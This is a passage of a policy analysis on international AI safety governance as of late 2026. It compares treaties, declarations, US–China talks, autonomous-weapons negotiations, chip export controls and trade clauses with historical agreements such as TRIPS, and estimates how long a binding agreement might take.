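The convention requires each party to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. If a city used AI to decide who gets housing benefit, for example, applicants would need a way to find out that AI was used and to contest the decision. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance, and the parties will meet regularly to review the treaty. The convention does not provide for trade sanctions.

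Three of the convention's exemptions matter a great deal for frontier AI. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, according to EU Monitor.

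The convention generally would not apply to a company that trained a model capable of helping design biological weapons and used it only on its own premises, although many safety researchers would want rules to apply at that point. The convention makes an exception for testing that threatens human rights, and a government could argue that testing such a model does. But the government would have to be willing to read the exception that way, and the company would probably disagree.

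The drafters also left governments a choice about companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other firms, it can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was among the governments that resisted covering companies automatically. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's rules to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would comply through its 2024 AI Act. Ratifying therefore required little new from the EU, just as national treatment had required little new from France and Belgium in 1883.

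By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately.

The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If all four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, having taken almost three years. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed and could supply them. The Patent Law Treaty started similarly, with enough members to enter into force but few of the important ones.

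The treaty's coverage time cannot be estimated yet. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but ratification seems very unlikely before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. China has not signed. Even if both ratified, the exemptions would leave out most of what governments now worry about in frontier AI. The treaty is therefore better evidence of how fast states can agree on general principles than of how fast they could agree on limits.

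### The UN panel and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not recommend policies. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, but the United States voted against them. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is planned for New York in 2027. Neither body can adopt binding rules, but they could make a later treaty easier by giving governments a shared account of the facts. The American vote suggests that even a shared account is contentious.

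In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, the first treaty-based organisation devoted to AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Stan does not name the United States or any EU member among the founders.

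Twelve months from proposal to signature is very fast for a treaty, but the signatories seem to have accepted few duties. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), a state media report, describes an agreement to promote cooperation, follow the purposes of the UN Charter and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". None of the provisions it mentions would require a developer to test a model or report an incident. China also presents the organisation as a way to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries, which gives those countries a reason to join that has little to do with safety.

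The organisation may become more important later, because it is a permanent institution in which China could propose technical standards or safety rules to friendly governments without first persuading the United States. For now, though, it includes only one of the two countries with the leading developers, and the United States has no obvious reason to join.

### Finland's call and the Paris Declaration

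Finland and Norway led a call for control of frontier AI, which was published on 21 September 2026, just before the yearly speeches at the UN. Twenty-one leaders from 20 countries signed it, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, along with the president of the European Commission. The supporters are more varied than those of most AI safety statements, and include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France, Britain, Japan and India were not on the original list.

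Garekar reported that the statement calls for binding international oversight, but the wording published by the President of Finland is more cautious. The leaders want mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models, but they ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. For example, governments would meet to discuss a new model that could carry out cyberattacks no earlier model could. The statement does not specify who would decide that a threshold had been crossed, or what governments would then have to do.

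Five days later, Singapore went slightly further by suggesting a UN framework convention. In the same speech, Balakrishnan said it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He also suggested an institution that could set technical standards, as UN agencies already do for telecommunications and nuclear energy. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common legal framework in his own speech.

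These were suggestions rather than a formal proposal to open talks, so none of the three measures of time has started. Specific duties can also take years to follow a framework convention. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first protocol with specific limits on emissions followed in 1997 and entered into force in 2005.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. The French presidency also calls it the Paris Call. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists all the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did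 not sign.

Some of the declaration's promises are fairly specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise shutdown mechanisms that also cover training and internal use, a stage of development that the Council of Europe convention mostly exempts. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so that others can compare them.

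Other parts commit the signatories to much less. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with what they already do. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information in good time and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadlines or penalties and appointed no one to check compliance.

They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise is only as strong as those standards. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the American government has not signed the declaration, so a French or Japanese regulator would have little influence over how they train a model in the United States. French or Japanese rules could still affect what the companies sell in those countries.

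The declaration came seven weeks after the September call and cites the call as part of its groundwork. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. A small group of willing states could probably turn parts of the declaration into a treaty fairly quickly, but a treaty without the United States and China would cover few of the most capable models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

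The United States and China have left most of these texts to other countries and talked directly with each other. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed at the Washington summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers for AI, with the next meeting to take place by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Some people have compared this channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

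Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into the computers of an American power grid, officials would now have an agreed way to contact each other, but it is not clear whether China would have to report the break-in or only answer questions about it. Even without such duties, a channel like this may stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it does not limit what either country builds.

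Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the understanding as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" operations at another. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but possibly not the second.

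The Chinese foreign ministry's account is vaguer. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry said Xi asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but described no specific safety mechanism. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding may go further, but it is hard to tell from one official's television interview.

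During the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. This is compatible with the talks with China. His government is willing to talk directly with its main rival, and can withdraw at any time, but it does not want an international body to set rules for American companies. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions on China that same week.

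China's position is harder to judge. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in a July speech in Shanghai, and China has signed more of the texts in the table than the United States. But it did not join the September call or the Paris Declaration, and its own organisation has so far imposed few obligations on it. China gives up nothing by supporting global rules as long as the United States is certain to refuse them. How much China is prepared to accept will become clear only if it has to respond to a draft that includes inspections or limits on training.

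Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce between their countries runs only until 10 January 2027, so tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. George Chen, a consultant she quotes, says that progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that easier deals can build trust first.

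### Autonomous weapons: twelve years without a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI question. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, though no army had yet used such lasers in war.

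Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in May 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. It then worked on possible elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In September 2026, after the experts adopted a report by consensus, more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate a binding text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

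Most governments in the talks on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war did not anticipate machines that choose targets. A commander is responsible for deciding whether an attack is lawful, and a machine cannot be put on trial. Russia says the existing laws already apply to these weapons. Both positions can be true, since a law may apply to a weapon and still be very hard to enforce when no person chose the target. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover few weapons anyone plans to build.

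The parties met in Geneva in the week before 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the meeting on its first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within one year.

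The delegates announced a compromise that gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. Governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single government could have blocked the mandate.

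The Swiss chairman called the result a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Brazil's ambassador was less satisfied, telling the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". For those who want a treaty, the outcome is better than the American proposal, because the group now has to produce a text, and in two years rather than five. But Russia and the United States gave up very little, because either can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028. The TRIPS mandate also used the word "elaborate", and governments argued for years about what it meant, but this time they have at least written their disagreement into the mandate.

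Negotiation time depends on where the count begins. By the end of 2028, governments will have talked for more than 14 years since their first meeting in 2014, almost twice as long as TRIPS took from mandate to signature. Counting from the new mandate gives only about two years, but leaves out the time governments spent disagreeing on whether to negotiate at all. Neither figure includes entry time or coverage time.

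Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate it elsewhere. In October 1996, after the same convention had failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty. They adopted it eleven months later, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

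## Which of these dynamics carry over to AI safety

The governments that wanted TRIPS controlled markets that other countries needed, and their largest companies wanted it too. Something similar could work for AI, since American companies design most of the advanced chips and China supplies most of the rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. But the two governments have mostly used these advantages against each other. Trade agreements have done more to protect AI companies from foreign regulators than to make them test their models.

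### Chips and cloud computing as bargaining tools

Most developing countries stood to lose access to foreign markets if they refused TRIPS. Countries that refuse an AI safety agreement could lose access to computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a company that cannot buy them can rent time on them from a data centre, often in another country.

The United States can change the terms of this access quickly. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding its chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), data centres and chip exporters must identify their customers' direct and indirect owners. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced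 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

In the 1980s, American tariffs took 21 months to get Brazil even to promise a patent law. The chip rule works faster because it applies to the sellers and doesn't require Brazil to pass a new law.

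In principle, a safety condition would be a small addition to the rule. The United States could license chips only for data centres that report large training runs, or only for countries that make developers test their models before release. But the rule is currently meant to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips, so whether a Chinese company owns a Malaysian data centre's customer matters much more than whether the customer trains its models safely.

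A promise of chips in return for accepting safety rules would be harder to make believable than the trade benefits of joining the WTO. Countries that joined in 1995 got tariff commitments in a treaty and could bring a case if another member broke them. Access to chips would depend on a licensing policy that Washington could tighten on its own. Malaysia and Indonesia had concluded trade agreements with the United States before November 2026, and the new rule covered them anyway. A country that accepted safety rules might reasonably want a binding promise of supply, but the United States is unlikely to give one while it treats chips as a matter of national security.

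The offer will also lose value if other countries learn to make good chips. Textile exporters could not create a substitute for the American market, but a country that can't buy American chips has a strong reason to make its own or buy them from China.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out in some detail how to link AI safety to trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, in practice mostly countries, and leave companies to national regulators. A country would qualify if it had put agreed minimum standards into law and had a regulator able to enforce them. One possible standard would require a licence to develop or deploy any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt.

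Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Suppose Velmora, the invented country that copied foreign medicines, now exports translation software and has no AI regulator. Certified countries would bar the software and every product that contained it, and Velmora's data centres would have trouble buying new chips. To get its customers back, Velmora would have to set up a regulator that satisfied the organization.

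In a stricter version, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained these trade bans. A country that kept buying from Velmora would risk its own certificate, and enforcement would continue unless the members agreed to stop it. This is meant to fix a common weakness of international enforcement. A government that punishes a breach with tariffs also hurts its own importers, so it may prefer to leave enforcement to others.

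Aviation is probably the best argument for the proposal, because it already works somewhat like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight of them falls short of the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. The two rivals therefore use one set of safety rules to decide who may fly into their territory, and neither has to trust the other's politics.

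AI regulators, though, are much further apart than aviation authorities, which largely agree on what makes an airline safe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, fifteen use only a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The EU and South Korea also use a number. A certifier would have to decide whether two such laws were equivalent even though they might not apply to the same models.

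The proposal also depends heavily on who joins first. If the EU, Japan and Brazil started the organization without the United States, they would have to bar products that contained American AI, including many made by their own companies. A German carmaker may have used an American model to design a part or write a line of software, and nobody could tell by looking at the finished car. The members would probably weaken the ban as a result. If both the United States and China joined, very few countries could realistically stay out. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and expand, but they also warn that if a few key markets left, many other members could follow.

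One argument for certification is that treaties with a trade component work better than others. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best. Only treaties governing trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. This result supports certification less than it seems to, because countries may simply comply more readily with trade treaties when they want the trade. A trade penalty might not make a safety treaty work equally well. The paper's finding that treaties with enforcement mechanisms had better results is more relevant.

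*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, takes the opposite approach to membership. The United States and China would start the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. They would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that still refused to join. States outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt the project.

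This would give the founders more leverage over a third country than the United States and the EC had in 1994, when no one proposed sabotaging drug factories to enforce the treaty. According to the proposal, most states will join willingly once they understand the risks. That may be optimistic, but few governments would give up American and Chinese trade for a training run they could not afford. Persuading the two founders is the difficult part, and by the proposal's own account, the political will does not yet exist.

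### Trade deals that protect source code

For now, trade linkage in AI mostly protects developers. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, compares ten agreements that the second Trump administration concluded with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. In all ten, the partner promises not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there.

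Each agreement lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or court case if it keeps the code confidential. Malaysia has the widest exceptions, which also cover software for critical infrastructure such as power grids. If an American model helped someone break into an Indonesian bank, Indonesia could open an investigation and demand the relevant code. But Indonesia would probably break the agreement if it required all foreign developers to submit their code before launching a model.

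The promise also covers any "particular technology, production process" or "other proprietary knowledge", while the exception mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. A frontier model's abilities depend largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and these are not source code in the ordinary sense. A developer could therefore argue that a partner government may not demand the weights even during an investigation. Nobody has tested this argument, and a government would surely dispute it.

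The penalties resemble those in the IP disputes. If Bangladesh breaks its agreement and talks fail, the United States can bring back the higher tariffs it announced in April 2025, on some or all Bangladeshi goods. No country faces a comparable tariff for failing to test an AI model.

The EU has asked for similar protection. Its trade agreement with India bars India from demanding source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software, including software inside products such as medical devices, according to *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026). The exceptions again cover investigations, inspections and court cases. Kushe, a trade adviser in India, argues that Indian regulators can look at the code only after something has gone wrong, while the EU keeps its own powers under the AI Act. India could argue that a routine check counts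 as an "inspection", but a company would have good grounds to object.

India's agreement with the United Kingdom is more careful than the EU–India agreement. It expressly recognises "algorithmic accountability" and does not protect descriptions of an algorithm outside the code, such as technical documentation. Negotiators can therefore protect trade secrets without excluding regulators. India could ask for similar wording when the EU–India agreement is reviewed after five years.

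Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* warned that such clauses would make it harder to hold companies responsible for their software. At the time, 86 WTO members were discussing one for an agreement on electronic commerce. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for the clause, partly to stay free to regulate technology companies, and negotiators left it out of the text they settled on in 2024. The United States then obtained the clause from one country at a time, much as it had obtained stricter patent rules outside the WTO. Ecuador signed its agreement in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Ecuador signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

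These clauses would not block a safety treaty that included the United States, since the parties could agree to set them aside. They also allow a good deal of testing, because an evaluator can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record the answer without seeing any code. But an inspector would need much more access to confirm how a company had trained the model, and the ten partner governments have given up much of their freedom to demand it. *AI governance and future digital trade policy*, a policy brief from Oxford, recommends removing the clauses or rewriting them to allow for AI regulation.

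### The United States and China

In the Uruguay Round, the United States, the EC and Japan eventually wanted much the same IP agreement, and most of the countries they pressed to accept it could do little to retaliate. By contrast, an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrict the United States and China before anyone else. Each government would have to limit its own companies and persuade the other to do the same.

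American leverage over China comes mainly from chips, and its strength is uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that there had been a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. He explained that China was trying to build its own chips, though it was probably many years behind. If Chinese companies don't want the chips they are allowed to buy, the United States gains little by threatening to withhold them.

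But weak orders for the H200 do not show that China can do without American chips. The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products to support domestic producers, and companies may also have hoped for better than second-tier chips. The new American rule exists because Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad, so they evidently still want them. Bessent, who was defending his government's policy, also had reason to describe China as both uninterested and behind. The best American chips are probably still worth a lot to Chinese developers, but less every year as Chinese chips improve.

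The United States would also have to be willing to sell China better chips. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will not sell the chips in return for a promise about testing, but it might if inspectors could monitor how Chinese data centres used them. The 2025 draft agreement would require roughly this kind of monitoring in both countries.

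China has shown that it can press the United States too. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two leaders extended their trade truce by two months there. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the November chip curbs to test the truce.

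Neither the United States nor China can dictate AI safety terms to the other the way the United States dictated patent terms to smaller countries. The tariff war that ended in the Phase One agreement of 2020 is a better guide. It produced some changes in Chinese law but left the hardest questions unresolved.

Equal strength could also help keep an agreement in place. If China trained a model above an agreed limit, the United States could stop selling it chips, and if an American company did so, China could stop selling rare earths. Each government could impose a penalty the other feared without needing a WTO panel. But a threat to cut off supplies works only if the supplies are flowing. Both governments already restrict these goods because of other disputes, so they would first have to relax the restrictions and then avoid reimposing them in quarrels over tariffs or Taiwan.

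Each side most needs restraint from the other, and neither chips nor rare earths can replace it. In 2025 the draft agreement estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American government that wanted a longer pause would need China to stop too, and China would need the same assurance about American companies. If both governments became worried enough about their own models, they might accept matching limits without a trade reward. If only one was worried, the other would probably demand a great deal in return, and no trade concession now under discussion looks large enough.

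### What developing countries want

Developing countries could resist stricter IP rules with their votes at WIPO and with factories that copied foreign products. Most of them have no frontier AI developer and cannot train a competing model, so they have less bargaining power over AI safety rules.

Developing countries' requests are still fairly clear. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on helping them build their own AI capacity. China proposed it, and more than 140 countries sponsored it. It asks for technical help, training and a larger role for developing countries in deciding how the world governs AI. For a country like Malawi, access to AI could mean models that work in Chichewa and computing power that its universities can afford. Capacity would include officials who can check a foreign company's safety claims.

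China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers members a seat and a possible share of the benefits in return for few duties, which is probably why most of the African and Asian founders that Stan counts joined. Russia and Cuba also have obvious reasons to like an organisation without the United States. Membership is therefore weak evidence of what any of these countries would do if someone proposed binding safety limits.

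Brazil was also a founder, and four months later it came under the new American chip licences. There is no sign that one caused the other, but together they make Brazil's choices easier to understand. A Brazilian official looking for a reliable AI partner could reasonably conclude that depending on Washington alone was unwise.

Some safety limits would place almost no burden on these countries. A ban on the largest training runs would have no immediate effect in Malawi, where nobody could pay for one. In the inequality that described why countries signed TRIPS, the cost C would be close to zero, so even a small benefit could be enough for them to sign. Medicine patents, by contrast, raised prices for patients straight away.

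The stronger, long-term objection is that a cap on training would stop newcomers while American and Chinese companies kept the powerful models they already had. Brazil's ambassador made a similar complaint about TRIPS. Supporters of a cap can reply that a disaster would hurt Brazilians too, but they would have a better case if the countries that kept the models also shared them.

Trager and colleagues try to give states reasons to join the organization they propose. It could monitor companies for countries that have no regulator of their own, so joining would be cheap, and it or a sister body would share safe AI systems. States without leading AI developers would have seats on its board. But the states with those developers would want more influence than the rest, and might stay out if they did not get it. One possible compromise is to reserve some board seats for them, as the International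 Atomic Energy Agency does for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

Sharing chips and models also conflicts with safety, because it gives the receiving country more of the capability that the agreement is meant to control. TRIPS had no close parallel to this problem. Trager and colleagues warn that states may use an inspection body to learn technical secrets, as some are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Extra time to comply, the main concession in TRIPS, would also work badly. If Malaysia had ten years before a training limit applied, a developer could move its largest training runs there.

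How much these countries can block depends on the kind of agreement. In a UN process that works by consensus, they could delay a text for years or tie it to demands for money and technology, as African countries at WIPO have tied a broadcasting treaty to copyright exceptions for libraries. They could not stop the United States, China, Britain and France from signing their own treaty on AI testing, which would cover most of the leading developers even if no African or Latin American country joined.

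A limit on training would need more members than a testing treaty. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil matter because companies can put data centres there, which is also why the United States singled them out in November. The 2025 draft agreement estimated that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years unless the limits applied worldwide. The demands of developing countries are a question of fairness and legitimacy in a testing treaty, but with a training limit some of these countries would also have something the founders need, as India did when its factories could copy any drug.

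### Companies for and against

The companies that lobbied for TRIPS stayed united because the agreement protected their income. There is no sign that AI companies would be as united in favour of limits on themselves.

Some of the largest companies have supported international rules in general terms. In 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft spoke in favour of international AI governance, and OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two Microsoft employees helped write the certification proposal, though it does not necessarily represent the company's views. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common capability limits, and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration.

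These statements make commercial sense. A company that alone stops training larger models may lose its customers and its best researchers to a rival. It loses much less if every rival has to stop too, so it can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. Some nineteenth-century opponents of patents wanted an international agreement for much the same reason.

Testing and licensing could even help the largest developers, which can afford teams of evaluators and lawyers that smaller competitors might not be able to pay for. This makes a treaty on testing easier to achieve, but it also gives governments a reason to be careful about letting the large developers write it.

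Much of the industry's trade lobbying, by contrast, aims to block foreign rules. CCIA, whose members have included Google, Meta and Amazon, says the ten American agreements could "significantly expand market access" and might serve as a model for later ones. This suggests that the industry would fight over how much inspectors could see. CCIA's members might still accept a binding duty to test models, since a company can accept evaluation while objecting to handing over its code.

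A cap on computation would divide companies further. Nvidia sells chips for large training runs, and cloud companies rent them out, so both would lose business. The 2025 draft agreement acknowledges likely costs for industry and financial markets. Developers that were behind might welcome a pause, unless it stopped them from catching up. Even a leading developer that favoured a cap in principle would want it set just above the amount of computation it already used.

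Companies are still likely to matter less than they did in the 1980s. Without the drug companies, few governments would have made patents on medicines a central demand in a trade round. Governments have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a serious incident could persuade them to act against the industry's wishes. But if that does not happen, it is hard to see who would push governments for an AI treaty the way Pfizer and IBM pushed them for TRIPS.

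### How many breaches an agreement could survive

Countries broke IP rules for years without destroying the system. Drug and film companies lost money in India and China but still earned it elsewhere, and governments could repair much of the damage by enforcing the rules later.

Some AI safety duties, like those in intellectual property treaties, still do some good when compliance is partial. If a country reports only half of its serious AI incidents, other governments still learn from that half. Tests at other companies remain useful even if one developer skips a required test. An agreement on reporting or testing could therefore survive a good deal of poor compliance, especially in its early years.

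Noncompliance does much more damage to limits on dangerous training, at least in some circumstances. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. They sign an agreement that would cut that chance to 0.1% for any developer that complies, but one ignores it.

| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 9.6% |
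| Nine comply; the tenth carries on as before | 1.9% |
| Nine comply; the tenth takes the lead with a riskier model, raising its own chance to 10% | 10.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows reflect a real disagreement about where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from accidents at each company, binding most developers removes most of the risk, even if one cheats. If it comes mainly from whoever builds the most powerful model, a developer gains more by cheating when everyone else has stopped. In the third row, the agreement leaves the world slightly worse off than having no agreement.

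The 2025 draft agreement is written for a case like the third row, because it assumes that a single superintelligence anywhere could threaten everyone. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Unlike a patent treaty, it would also need to track equipment, because it would ban holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

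Such limits also become easier to break over time. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that first needed 10²⁴ calculations, enough to be banned, would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and its developer could train it just below the level at which monitoring begins. This is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms. Copying a drug, by contrast, doesn't make the next drug easier to invent.

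Slow enforcement would also be a problem. The American WTO case over Chinese piracy took almost three years to change any rules. That delay was acceptable for films, but a developer can complete a large training run in months. Tariffs imposed afterward might discourage the next run, but they could not remove the finished model.

A training limit would not have to collapse at the first violation. Many breaches would be small, such as a late report or a run slightly over the threshold, and a treaty that treated every breach as fatal would not last long. Governments would need to agree in advance which breaches warranted a warning and which warranted a much stronger response. The stronger response to a small state could be sanctions or a cut in its chip supply. The other members might have no response they were willing to use against the United States or China, so a training limit could probably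 survive some cheating by its weaker members but very little by the two strongest.

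## How long a binding AI safety agreement might take

No government has negotiated a treaty that limits frontier AI, so estimates of how long one would take have to be based on other kinds of agreements. Trade agreements offer the most data, because states have signed many of them and usually announced when the talks began.

### What slows trade talks down

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced talks and when they announced a deal. The gap averaged 28 months but varied widely.

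They then estimated the chance that ongoing talks would end in a deal at any given moment. By their figures, doubling the number of countries cuts that chance by about 36%, and including countries from different regions halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner. Whether the United States or the EU took part made no measurable difference.

As a rough illustration, if the chance of a deal stayed the same from month to month, talks among twenty countries would take about 4.4 times as long as talks between two. A deal that two countries could reach in 18 months would then take twenty countries about six and a half years. The history of the GATT looks broadly similar. Its first round had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But the agenda grew along with the membership, and the pattern has exceptions. The 1950–51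 round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next round had 26 and took sixteen.

The Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, separately examined 20 bilateral US trade deals. The average deal took a year and a half to agree, according to Hutt's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* (2016). Deals signed in a presidential election year took about 40% less time, probably because presidents wanted to finish what they had started. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) charts the same data and puts the average time from launch to implementation at 45 months, so the 27 months after signing were longer than the negotiations. Jordan's deal took four months to agree and a year and a half to implement. Panama's took eight and a half years in all, partly because of American concerns about its labour practices and tax secrecy.

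These averages probably underestimate how long an AI agreement would take. Both samples include only talks that ended in a deal, so they leave out failures such as the Free Trade Area of the Americas, where talks among 34 governments stalled in 2005. Trade deals also give exporters something to lobby for, while limits on AI training would not.

### The IP timetables, moved to 2026

Singapore raised the idea of a UN framework convention in September 2026, exactly 40 years after ministers gave the mandate for TRIPS. Ministers signed the TRIPS text in April 1994, so a convention that followed the same timetable would have a text in April 2034. The Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind readers took four years and one month from proposal to text. At that pace, the convention would have a text in October 2030.

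| Timetable | Text | In force | Main states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | January 2029 | May 2030 | 2049 |
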